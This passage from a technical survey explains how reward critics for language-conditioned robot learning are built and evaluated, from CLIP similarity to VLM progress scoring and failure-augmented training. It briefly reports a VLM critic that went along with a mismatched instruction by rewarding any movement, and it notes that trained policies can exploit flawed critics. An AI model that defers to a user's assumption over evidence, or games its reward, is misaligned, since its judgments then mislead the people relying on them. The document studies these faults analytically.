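*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses Python code as the reward function instead of a neural network. A language model writes a set of reward functions, tests how well each one separates expert states from other states, and rewrites the better ones after looking at their mistakes. For the BabyAI tasks, the expert states were only the last state of each demonstration, so the method had to learn the goal from examples of finished tasks, as AGILE does. A single reward function for many instructions led to 92% success, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for an adversarial critic. *GRACE* used 8 demonstrations per task, while the adversarial critic had 2,000. But its code read the grid as a table of object types and colours, and Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks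 are better suited to raw pixels.

### Matching actions to instructions

An instruction can also describe movements. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) uses Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent can explore for a long time without earning any reward, and gives the example instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

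The LEARN network takes as input the instruction and a list of how often the agent has used each of the game's 18 actions so far. It does not use the screen image. If the agent has taken ten actions, of which six were "left", two were "jump" and two were "do nothing", the list contains 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and fifteen zeros. The network outputs the probability that the list and the instruction belong together. To create the training data, online workers wrote instructions for 2,708 three-second clips of people playing, which gave 6,870 usable instructions. The negative examples paired a clip's actions with another clip's instruction, or an instruction with random actions.

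LEARN can't detect whether a task is finished, so the game still supplied a reward of 1 at the goal. LEARN added a small bonus whenever the match between actions and instruction improved. Over 15 tasks and 500,000 steps of training each, agents completed an average of 1,529 successful episodes with the bonus and 903 without it. With the bonus, learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one, which involved the word "jump". Goyal and colleagues suspect the network handled the word poorly because players usually jump while moving left or right, and people say "jump" for those moves as well as for jumping in place.

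A list of action frequencies doesn't record the order of actions or the objects involved. "Go left, then down the ladder" and "go down the ladder, then left" call for the same list, and so do "go left towards the skull" and "go left away from the skull". LEARN learns a link between words and buttons, which concerns how a task is carried out and wouldn't carry over to other controls.

### Describing what a robot has already done

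Goal states and demonstrations both require someone to carry out the task first. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) instead started with recordings of a robot that often failed at its intended task, then asked online workers to write a command that matched what it had done. If the robot tried to pick up a marker but missed, the recording could still serve as a successful example of "reach to the marker".

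The LOReL critic takes the first image of an attempt, the current image and the instruction, and predicts whether the change between the images satisfies the instruction. Each positive training example pairs the first and last images of an episode with that episode's description. Some negative examples pair a description with images from an episode that has a different description. Others use the correct images in reverse order, since a drawer that goes from open to closed is not an example of "open the drawer".

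None of these negatives come from the agent, so their labels don't become less accurate as the agent improves. Some are still mislabeled, because two descriptions can mean the same thing ("open the drawer" and "pull the drawer out"). The critic also never trains on the agent's attempts to exploit it.

Nair and colleagues used the critic to plan. A separate model predicted what the camera would show after a sequence of actions, the critic scored the predicted images, and the robot carried out the best sequence. In simulation, with 50,000 episodes of random movement and descriptions written by a program, the method succeeded in 56% of trials on six tasks, more than 25% better than behavioural cloning. Cloning was at a disadvantage because it copies the actions in the data, which were random, while the critic needed only the outcomes.

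When volunteers rephrased the instructions, for example as "spin nozzle left" instead of "turn faucet left", the success rate fell only to 46%. Without a pretrained language model to encode the sentences, the success rate was 40% with the original wording and 21% with the rephrased wording. Much of the critic's tolerance for new wording therefore came from pretraining on text rather than from the robot data.

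On a real robot arm, with 3,000 recorded episodes, the method succeeded in 66% of trials across five tasks, with ten trials each. Without the reversed images as negatives, the average fell to 36%. Success at opening the left drawer dropped from 90% to 30% and at moving a stapler from 50% to 0%, while the two reaching tasks didn't change. A critic trained without reversed images can do well in training by recognising which objects are in view, without learning which way they should move. In simulation, where the scene was always the same, removing the reversed images lowered success by one percentage point, but removing the images with other descriptions lowered it from 56% to 27%.

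Annotation quality mattered just as much. In nearly half of the real episodes, workers reported that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. Removing these episodes raised success from 26% to 66%. The design also can't detect whether the robot closed a drawer slowly, because a pair of images doesn't show speed.

### Captions without annotators

*Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) replaced the annotators with a program that captioned images of a simulated robot arm moving at random among blocks. To find each object the user might mention, such as "red block", the program used CLIP to match the phrase to the image, and a second technique to highlight the part of the image most responsible for the match. It took the brightest point as the object's position. Simple rules then turned positions into captions.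 For example, A is "on top of" B if their horizontal positions differ by less than one threshold and A is above B by less than another.

The critic is a CLIP-style model trained on these images and captions. During reinforcement learning, it gives a reward of 1 if the goal sentence matches the image better than a set of alternative sentences, and 0 otherwise. CLIP's own similarity score wasn't good enough for this. The score for "close to" rose as a blue object approached a yellow one, but dipped in the image where they were closest. CLIP could find the objects but not identify the relation between them, so the relation came from the rules.

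On pushing, stacking and placing tasks, agents trained with this critic did as well as agents whose reward came from the simulator's exact positions and agents whose critic had trained on real images of the goal. But these were only three tasks, with three training runs each. The method also saves less labour than it appears to, because its rules are a hand-written interpreter for nine spatial relations, the kind of program AGILE was supposed to make unnecessary. The thresholds in those rules determine what "on top of" means to the critic. The user also has to list in advance the objects that instructions will mention.

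### Using language to decide what matters

In all of these methods, a set of examples usually fits more than one meaning. If a robot arm carries a mug in a wide curve around a laptop and happens to pass close to a person, the demonstration fits "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the person" equally well. More demonstrations would resolve the ambiguity, but they take a lot of work to collect. Masked IRL (Hwang et al.) uses the instruction to narrow down the possible meanings.

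Before training, GPT-4o reads each instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers in the critic's input are relevant to it. Training then combines the inverse reinforcement learning loss with a second term:

L = L_IRL + λ · Σ |r(s with one irrelevant number changed) − r(s)|

where λ sets the weight of the second term and the sum runs over the irrelevant numbers. Suppose the instruction is "stay away from the laptop". Training adds a random amount to the person's position, and if the reward moves from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty is 0.3. The critic can change its reward freely when the laptop moves.

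Hwang and colleagues tried the more obvious approach of setting the irrelevant numbers to zero. It did poorly with GPT-4o's markings, because one wrong mark permanently removes a number the critic needs. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark.

The same team also dealt with vague instructions. If a person says only "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the person was avoiding. In a test with six preferences, it recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

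The team measured how often the critic preferred the better of two trajectories. Fu and colleagues' approach needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match Masked IRL. In a test on a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, each critic picked a trajectory from a fixed set. The gap between the critic's pick and the best trajectory was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL than with Fu and colleagues' approach. It was 59.4% smaller when the markings were perfect, so GPT-4o's mistakes made the picks worse.

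These experiments only ranked existing trajectories, so they don't show what would happen if a policy trained against the reward and could exploit it. The method also needs inputs where each number has a fixed meaning. In a camera image, the pixels that show the laptop at one moment may show the table at the next, so a fixed list of relevant pixels wouldn't work.

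## Can a pretrained vision-language model act as the critic without training?

Every critic in the previous section learned from examples of its task, such as goal states, demonstrations or captioned recordings. A zero-shot critic is a VLM pretrained on general images and text, and the user adds only a sentence that describes the goal. In 2022, Mahmoudieh and colleagues found CLIP's own similarity score inadequate as a reward. A year later, Rocamonde and colleagues used the largest public CLIP model, with no extra training, to teach a simulated humanoid robot to kneel.

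### One sentence per pose

The reward at each step was the cosine similarity between an image of the robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The team kept the first wording they tried for every task. Most of the poses have no programmed reward, so one of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the attempt's 100 steps.

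The simulated robot succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight tasks: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at standing with its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The one-legged pose may be physically impossible because the robot has round feet. Standing with hands on hips or arms crossed looks much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't detect such a small difference.

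The results also depended on how the simulator drew the scene. With the standard graphics, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours and background raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. The same was true in MountainCar, a simple benchmark where a car must reach the top of a hill. Training failed with the default, rather abstract drawing, but usually reached 100% after the team added textures to the car and the mountain. Their explanation is that realistic images are closer to the ones CLIP was trained on.

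They also had to change the rules of CartPole, a benchmark in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward teaches the agent to balance, because it collects more reward in a longer episode. Even a useless critic would have passed that test. CLIP's reward still taught the agent to balance after they removed the rule.

Model size mattered most. In a comparison of four CLIP models on the kneeling task, with two training runs each, agents trained with the largest model had a success rate of 100%, while those trained with the three smaller models had a success rate of 0%.

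### Taking the scenery out of the score

Cosine similarity compares the sentence with everything in the image, including the floor and the background. Goal-baseline regularization, the optional correction that Rocamonde and colleagues propose, adds a second sentence for the neutral scene, such as "a humanoid robot". It then measures how far the image has moved from the neutral sentence towards the goal sentence. If g, b and s are the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, the reward is

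R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain cosine similarity, and at α = 1 it ignores everything that doesn't lie along the line.

Suppose embeddings had three dimensions, with the two sentences at g = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0) and the third coordinate representing scenery. The images s₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) and s₂ = (0.707, 0.707, 0) are both halfway between the sentences, but only s₁ contains scenery. Plain cosine similarity to g gives them 0.5 and 0.707, so the agent could increase its reward by moving to a spot with less background, without kneeling any further. With full projection, both images map to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the closest point on the line through g and b. The squared distance from that point to g is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5,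 and subtracting half of it from 1 gives both images a reward of 0.75.

A third image, s₃ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.775), is closer to kneeling but has a cluttered background. Plain cosine similarity ranks it below s₂, and the correction puts it above s₂.

| Image | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: halfway, much scenery | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| s₂: halfway, no scenery | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
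| s₃: further along, much scenery | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The correction made less difference on the humanoid than in this example. The five successes above were achieved without it (α = 0). On labelled images of kneeling, it improved the reward for all four CLIP models, and most for the small ones. But it didn't fix any of the three failed tasks, and stronger settings made them worse. Projection can only remove information, so it can't help if CLIP's embedding doesn't encode the position of the arms.

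### Testing a reward function without training a policy

Training a policy for every version of a critic is slow, and so is watching the results. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also used the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which compares two reward functions directly. Two functions can return different numbers and still lead to the same best policy, for example if one is always twice the other. EPIC first converts both to a standard form that removes bonuses with no effect on the best policy. It then computes their correlation ρ over a set of states or transitions, and the distance is

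D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 if the two functions agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

When a person has labelled each image 1 for "kneeling" or 0 for "not kneeling", the correlation has a simple form:

ρ = (σ_labels / σ_CLIP) × (mean CLIP score of goal images − mean CLIP score of the rest)

where σ is the standard deviation. If half the images show kneeling, σ_labels is 0.5. If CLIP's scores average 0.30 for those images and 0.26 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.025, then ρ = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 and D is about 0.32. The absolute scores don't matter, only how cleanly they separate the two groups.

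As the CLIP models got larger, the EPIC distance to the human labels shrank smoothly, but the trained robot's success rate stayed at 0% for three models and then jumped to 100%. So a developer can use EPIC to tell which of two critics is better, but not whether the better one is good enough to train with.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC because the conversion to standard form evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. This matters little for a critic that scores single states, because the conversion then only subtracts a constant. The choice of images is a bigger problem. Rocamonde and colleagues took their images from a robot trained with the largest CLIP model. A robot trained with a smaller model would have visited other states, perhaps including some where that model gives far too much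 reward, and the test could miss those states.

### Percentages from shuffled frames

An obvious next step after CLIP is to show a generative VLM the whole video and ask how complete the task is in each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues found in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) that this produces steadily rising percentages for nearly every video, whatever the robot does, since the order of the frames is enough to produce a plausible answer.

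Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the video's frames but keeps the first in place, because a video played backwards often looks just as plausible and the VLM needs to know where the task began. The VLM then writes a task-completion percentage for each shuffled frame. It can see its earlier answers, which helps keep the numbers consistent. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, includes a warning that the robot may move away from the goal and an instruction to give negative percentages if the scene gets worse than it was at the start.

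Ma and colleagues introduced Value-Order Correlation (VOC) to evaluate GVL without progress labels. VOC is the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. If the predictions for four frames, listed in their true order, are 0, 30, 20 and 100, the middle two are swapped and the VOC is 0.8. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, GVL had an average VOC of 0.74 on a large dataset of one-armed robot demonstrations. When the team asked about each frame separately, the average on a subset of the same data was −0.08. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, GVL's median VOC was 0.12, rising to 0.37 with one solved example in the prompt.

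GVL can also detect success indirectly. A failed attempt often contains repeated or aimless movements, which make its frames hard to put back in order, so a low VOC suggests failure. On six simulated tasks, counting only videos with a VOC above 0.5 as successes gave 71% precision and 71% recall. Asking the VLM directly whether the task had succeeded gave 33% precision and 73% recall. But the VOC rule is likely to miss smooth failures, such as a robot neatly placing the wrong object in a bowl, because their frames still have a clear order.

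### The probability of "True"

GVL worked poorly with open-weight models. TOPReward, from Chen and colleagues, uses the model's probability of answering "True" instead of a written percentage. The team compared the two methods on 497 successful robot episodes, using the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The VOC was 0.32 for GVL and 0.94 for TOPReward. Robometer, a critic trained on robot video, scored 0.86.

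The question has to ask whether the task is complete. The team also tried using the probability of the instruction's words given the video, but this worked less well, probably because the word "apple" in "peel the apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple is in view, whether or not the robot is peeling it.

TOPReward is sensitive to prompt formatting. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the prompt in the models' chat format, the Qwen model's VOC fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Google's interface for Gemini requires a chat format, and TOPReward did worse than GVL on it, scoring 0.43 to GVL's 0.57. Using a larger model didn't reliably help. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86 on the 497 episodes, lower than the smaller one.

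A high VOC is also weak evidence that a critic is good. *Yuheng* points out that a critic that ignores the images and returns the frame number gets a nearly perfect score on successful demonstrations. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from about 19% to 0.6%. So TOPReward does respond to the instruction, at least when the instruction is for a different task, which is an easier test than a near miss at the right task.

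### Describing the video before judging it

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, found that zero-shot critics tend to go along with the instruction even when the video contradicts it. In their example, a robot folds a shirt, but the prompt asks GPT-5.3 to score a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt". GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that used the amount of pixel change between frames as the reward, so any movement would have scored well. The team calls this confirmation bias and attributes it to training on human feedback, which makes models unlikely to challenge a user's assumptions. They didn't test that explanation, but the behaviour is a serious fault in a critic because it most needs to catch failed attempts.

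Their remedy, Describe and Assess, splits the work into separate calls to a VLM with no shared memory:

1. An extractor sees the video and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, relevant or not.
2. A describer sees the video and the list, but not the instruction. It writes down what the robot and the objects do in each frame, and its prompt tells it not to judge what the robot is trying to accomplish.
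3. An assessor sees the instruction and the descriptions, but not the video. It first writes what the scene would look like if the task were completely finished, and then gives each frame a percentage relative to that.

In the shirt example, the describer's input would identify the shirt as relevant, but not say whether the robot should fold or unfold it. The assessor would then have to compare "unfold the shirt" with a description of a shirt being folded. Under the assessor's prompt, a different object that could serve the same purpose is not an acceptable substitute, and progress can decrease.

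In one test, a robot was told to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee beans but stopped pouring at 14.8. The assessor wrote that the scale should read 16.0 g, yet gave the final frames a score of 92%. In another test, a robot touched a lamp's switch without flipping it. The score rose to 30% while the gripper was on the switch and was back at 0% by the end. The final score is right, but an agent trained on the intermediate scores would earn reward for touching the switch.

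Memmel and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by switching them on and off, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the model. They measured Kendall's tau, which compares the critic's ranking of good, mediocre and failed attempts with the true ranking. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and 0.6 means roughly 80% of pairs are in the right order.

| Separate description, without the instruction | Object list | Written success criterion | Kendall's tau |
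|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.561 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.343 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.546 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

Hiding the instruction from the describer helps only in combination with the object list. On its own it does harm, because the describer may leave out the object the task is about. The written success criterion helps in every combination and takes almost no effort to add, so it is the best choice for a developer who wants only one part of this method.

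The same paper has the clearest evidence against VOC as a measure. The team recorded a benchmark of 14 new tasks in which half of the attempts were failures. Asking the VLM a single direct question gave a VOC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for Describe and Assess, but its Kendall's tau was 0.23 lower. The direct question was worse at telling successes from failures, even though it produced steadily rising curves.

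### Results on real robots

Memmel and colleagues then used the scores to train a robot arm to "put the fruit in the bowl". Its pretrained policy kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded only 10% of the time. Describe and Assess gave the ice cream attempts a reward of zero, and after about 90 minutes of reinforcement learning the success rate was 100%. TOPReward gave high rewards for both objects, and the success rate ended at 5%, an example of the smooth failure described above, in which the robot carries out the wrong task competently.

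In two further tasks, a two-armed robot learned from a fixed set of recordings of mixed quality. When the robot had to move a red book from a shelf to a grey box, plain imitation succeeded 20% of the time. Training with scores from Describe and Assess raised this to 100%, and the best rival critic reached 85%. When the robot had to pull out a particular book and put it on the table, plain imitation was already competitive, but training with the scores cut the average time from 28.5 seconds to 18.8. These are good results, but they cover only three tasks, all chosen by the team.

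Because the assessor works in text, it can also explain a failure. Memmel and colleagues tested this with a language model that wrote code to control a simulated robot and could retry after failing. The model solved 40.6% of the tasks when given only its earlier code and whether each attempt had worked, and 51.4% when also given the assessor's explanation of the failure.

In this method, the assessor never sees the video, so it can't correct mistakes in the description. Distances and angles that are hard to put into words are hard to score. The describer needs the complete attempt, so the score comes too late to stop a robot partway through. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring each attempt took about 24 seconds and cost 3.5 cents, or $350 for 10,000 attempts. That is cheap compared with a person's time. But the method is far too slow to score every step as it happens, which CLIP can do.

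### Do better models make special training unnecessary?

Describe and Assess is only a set of prompts, so it can run on a new VLM as soon as one comes out. Memmel and colleagues tried it with 28 models from four families, using price as a rough measure of capability, and found that it ranked attempts better with more capable models. GVL improved much more slowly, and TOPReward got worse. On an existing benchmark, Describe and Assess reached a Kendall's tau of 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 0.65 for Robometer, the best specially trained critic there.

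The prompts may also matter less as models improve. On a benchmark that grades finished attempts from 1 to 5, Describe and Assess with GPT-6 Astra was off by 0.63 points on average, and so was the older GPT-5.5 when simply asked for a grade at a very high reasoning setting. With Gemini 4 Argon, a direct question did as well as the full method on the existing benchmark, though not on the team's own new tasks. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained Argon on that benchmark's data, because it advertises the model for estimating robots' progress. If so, Argon did receive special training, but as part of training the base model.

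The best case for special training comes from *Yuheng*, whose critic uses a few labelled frames from one successful demonstration as a reference scale. On 1,101 attempts at 90 unfamiliar tasks, about 60% of them unsuccessful, the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 75.7 across three agreement measures. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored nearly as high, at 75.5, with the same reference frames, while the best earlier trained critic scored 64.9.

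But *Yuheng* does this with a much smaller model. Even its 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.3, and its estimates were off from the true percentage in each frame by an average of 11.3 points, against 12.0 for Astra. The larger version's error was 9.8. Astra's result isn't purely zero-shot either, because it had reference frames to work from, which most of the older critics did not. The benchmark's labels come from the same annotation procedure as *Yuheng*'s training data, with human corrections, which may favour *Yuheng* slightly.

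All of these benchmarks use recorded attempts. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks, and neither kind of critic did well. The average success rate was 4.5% with TOPReward and between 4.4% and 11.8% with four specially trained critics, compared with 8.8% for a plain reward at the end of the task. They got 49.0% by asking an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model a narrower question, whether the robot had finished the current step. The comparison is uneven because code with access to the simulator's exact state supplied the dense reward within each step. Still, the result suggests that the choice of question can matter more than whether the critic was specially trained.

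In that set-up, hand-written rules for deciding when a step of the task was finished did better than the VLM overall, at 58.8%. The VLM did better than the rules on tasks with cloth and liquids, where it is hard to write a rule for "folded" or "poured". It also did better when the team queried it less often. On one group of tasks, success was 31.4% with a check every 128 steps and 12.7% with a check every 16. Each check is another chance for the model to answer "yes" too early, and a wrong "yes" permanently moves the robot on to the next step of the task.

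Recent models still mark tasks as complete too early. In *MotorMind* (2026), a single pretrained VLM controls a robot without further training, and most of the system's remaining errors come from misjudging where things are and marking unfinished tasks as complete.

A developer who can pay for a leading model no longer has much reason to train a critic to grade finished attempts. Training still makes sense when the critic has to be small, fast or accurate frame by frame. But even *Yuheng* depends on the large general models, which generated the progress labels for its 16,321 training videos.

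## How are critics trained on large collections of robot video?

Recordings of robots are plentiful, but most show success. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories, contains about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. Policies, however, mostly fail at the start of reinforcement learning. In the robot experiments of *RoboReward*, for example, policies started with success rates of 5% and 10% on the two tasks. A critic has to score those failures correctly even though its training data contains hardly any. If every training video should get the top score, a critic can fit the data perfectly by giving every video that score.

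AGILE's critic trained on failures the agent produced while learning. The critics in this section train on recordings before the agent starts, so their designers have to find or make failures in advance. To compare the options, suppose a robot has to put a marker in a pen holder while a camera records eight frames. The robot reaches for the marker, grips it, lifts it and carries it towards the holder. It drops the marker in the fifth frame, and in the last three the empty gripper moves to the holder and opens. A good progress score would climb to about 0.5 and then fall.

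### Progress by the clock

The cheapest label is the time. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets a progress of t/T, so eight frames get 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1. Nobody has to watch the video. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a small network on top of frozen image and text encoders with the loss

L = Σ (R(first t frames, instruction) − t/T)² + Σ R(first t frames of an unrelated video, instruction)²

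This pulls the score towards the clock when the video matches the instruction, and towards 0 when it doesn't.

Clock labels assume that every second brings the task closer to completion, which is wrong whenever the demonstrator hesitates, has to try again, or leaves the camera running after the task is done. For the dropped marker, they would assign 0.625 to the drop and 1 to opening an empty gripper, even though the task failed. Designers therefore use clock labels only on successful videos. But then the labels never go down, and a network can do well by estimating how long the video has been running.

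Zhang and colleagues' network needs some information about the order of the frames to tell a push from a pull. The usual method is to attach a position code to every frame, but they attached one only to the first. When they tried codes on every frame, the network's score followed time more closely on unseen demonstrations (the rank correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.85), but its ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts got worse (the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71).

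### Ranking moments instead of measuring them

A weaker assumption is that later moments in a successful video are better than earlier ones, by some unknown amount. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, combined this with contrastive learning. Their network starts from CLIP's encoders, but a transformer then processes the caption and the frames together and outputs a score S, because comparing two separate embeddings lost too much detail about the task. One part of the loss trains the network to match N videos with their N captions, as in CLIP. The other part is

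L_rank = (α/N) Σ max(0, S(first t frames) − S(first t + 1 frames))

where the sum covers every moment in all N videos and α sets the weight. If the scores for a successful video run 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, only the dip from 0.5 to 0.4 adds to the loss.

Failed attempts, if there are any, get no caption and serve only as extra wrong answers in the matching task. This critic would learn from the video of the dropped marker to score "put the marker in the pen holder" higher with a successful video than with the failed one, but not that the attempt started to go wrong in frame 5. Without failures, the network can solve much of the matching task by checking which objects are in the scene, as LOReL could without its reversed images.

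The team tested the critic on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They added its score to a true reward for success, and measured each policy at the point in training where a hand-designed reward would have solved the task. Over 25 tasks, the average success rate was 58% with the true reward alone and 78% with the addition of a critic trained on 2,000 successful and about 1,600 failed attempts from the same simulator. On six tasks new to the critic, the rates were 41% without it and 72% with it. The LOReL critic, retrained on the same data, reached 59%.

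They also trained a version on 698,000 Open X-Embodiment recordings of real robots, only 0.33% of which show the kind of arm used in the simulator. This again tests whether knowledge of what to achieve carries over when the way of achieving it changes. The success rate was 63%, which is 5 percentage points higher than with the true reward alone, and nearly all of the gain came from the harder tasks. So some knowledge of the goals carried over to a different body and different visual surroundings, but the gain was only a quarter of that from training on video from the simulator itself.

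### Making failures out of successes

Zhang and colleagues rewind successful videos to give the critic labels that go down. They play a video up to a random frame and then run it backwards for a while. If they rewind a marker video from frame 4, the labels are 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125. The rewound video looks a little like a robot losing its grip. Without rewinding, the correlation with the true ranking of attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

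But in the rewound video, the gripper carries the marker back to the table and lets go. In a real drop, the marker falls and the gripper keeps moving without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound sequences are physically impossible, but argue that these do no harm because the critic will never encounter them in use. That is reasonable, but the critic will encounter real drops, and the training data still contain none. Rewinding also can't produce a video in which the robot picks up the wrong object.

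The critic trained on 100 demonstrations of 20 Meta-World tasks and about 356,000 Open X-Embodiment trajectories. On eight new tasks, policies trained with its scores reached 79% success after 100,000 steps, about twice the rate of policies trained with Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while the same hour with Video-Language Critic raised it from 8% to 10%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Video-Language Critic trained only on the small set of demonstrations, although it was designed for large collections. On the real robot, a person also told the system when each attempt had succeeded and reset the scene afterwards.

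*RoboReward* pairs successful videos with new instructions. A VLM describes a video in detail, a language model writes other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all, and a further check discards the bad ones. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can then serve as partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and as a complete failure at "clean the pot on the stove". *RoboReward* also cuts successful videos short and keeps the original instruction. From a successful marker video, this pipeline could produce a failure at "put the marker in the drawer" and a half-finished attempt that stops at frame 4, but neither would show the robot dropping the marker.

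The critic grades the whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The team chose this scale after an experiment in simulation. In it, policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no score, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale. Critics that graded more accurately also tended to produce better policies (correlation 0.83).

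The training set has 45,072 graded examples. Some come from RoboArena, a collection of real policy evaluations that includes natural failures scored by people. The team's benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has another 2,831 examples, each checked by a person. The 8-billion-parameter critic was off by 0.665 grades on average, compared with 0.892 for the Qwen model it started from and 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the other models.

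How much did the artificial failures contribute? The team retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter critic without some of its data:

| Training data | Error on whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures greatly improved results on the benchmark as a whole, but made no real difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. Failures in the rest of the benchmark were made by the same clipping and relabelling as those in the training data, so part of the large gain there comes from that similarity. *RoboReward* concludes that a general critic needs artificial failures in order to cover more robots and scenes than RoboArena does. This is plausible, but the table can't show whether artificial failures also help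 the critic judge natural failures on those other robots.

### Staging failures in a simulator

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *DenseReward* that clipped or relabelled videos never show a missed grasp or a dropped object. They therefore generate these failures in a simulator. A program plans each attempt in five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move, place) and then disrupts one of them. For example, it shifts the target of the grasp so that the gripper misses the object, or twists the arm while it carries the object until the object slips out. Automatic checks discard attempts in which the disruption didn't cause a failure.

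The program has the time of each failure, so it can label every frame. For the dropped marker, the labels would climb to 0.5 and then decline, perhaps to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These labels match what happened more closely than any others in this section. But the gradual decline is only a convention, since a marker lying on the table is no further from the holder in frame 8 than in frame 6.

The dataset has 26,579 episodes, of which 12,481 come from the new simulator pipeline and the rest from existing collections. On the team's own test set, DenseReward's progress estimates were off by 0.081 on average. Training it without failures raised the error to 0.131. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter critic had an error of 0.230 and Robometer 0.366, but these comparisons are weak evidence. Robometer did worse than the untrained Qwen model it was built from (0.289), which suggests that the test largely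 measures agreement with the team's own labelling rules. DenseReward's error was also higher, at 0.259, on the part of the test set that shows real robots.

On a real arm, Fang and colleagues added the critic's score to a reinforcement learning method that already had a success signal. The success rate rose from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. With ten trials per task, these gains are two and three extra successes. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) continues the work on failure data by training a reward model on a diverse set of robot failures.

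### Comparing whole attempts

It is hard to say whether the attempt with the dropped marker got 10% or 40% of the way, but easy to see that an attempt that ended with the marker in the holder was better. Robometer (Liang et al.) uses such comparisons to learn from failures that have no progress labels. Its dataset, RBM-1M, has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot body and includes failed attempts as well as demonstrations, videos of people and simulations.

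During training, the critic takes an instruction and two videos. Both have eight frames, so their length can't reveal which is better. The loss has three parts:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss trains the critic to pick the better of two videos. A head takes a token that has access to both videos and outputs a number z, and σ(z) is the predicted probability that the first video is better. The loss is −log σ(z) if the first video is better and −log(1 − σ(z)) otherwise. At z = 2, the predicted probability is 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the critic is right and 2.13 if it is wrong.

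The progress loss applies only to the video in first position and uses the clock labels described above. The progress head assigns probabilities to ten intervals, so training splits each label between the two nearest intervals. For example, a label of 0.5 puts half the probability on the interval centred at 0.45 and half on the one centred at 0.55. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the head's output.

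The success loss uses a label of 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for all earlier frames. Because 0 is far more common, training gives the rarer label extra weight. These labels are accurate only if the recording ends when the task is finished, so the team checked ten trajectories from each source to see when that happened.

Liang and colleagues build the pairs in three ways. For the instruction "put the marker in the pen holder", they could look like this:

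| Pair | Preferred video | Progress labels for the other video |
|---|---|---|
| A success and the dropped marker | The success | None |
| A success and a video of a drawer being opened | The success | 0 in every frame |
| A success and a rewound copy of it | The forward version | Rising, then falling |

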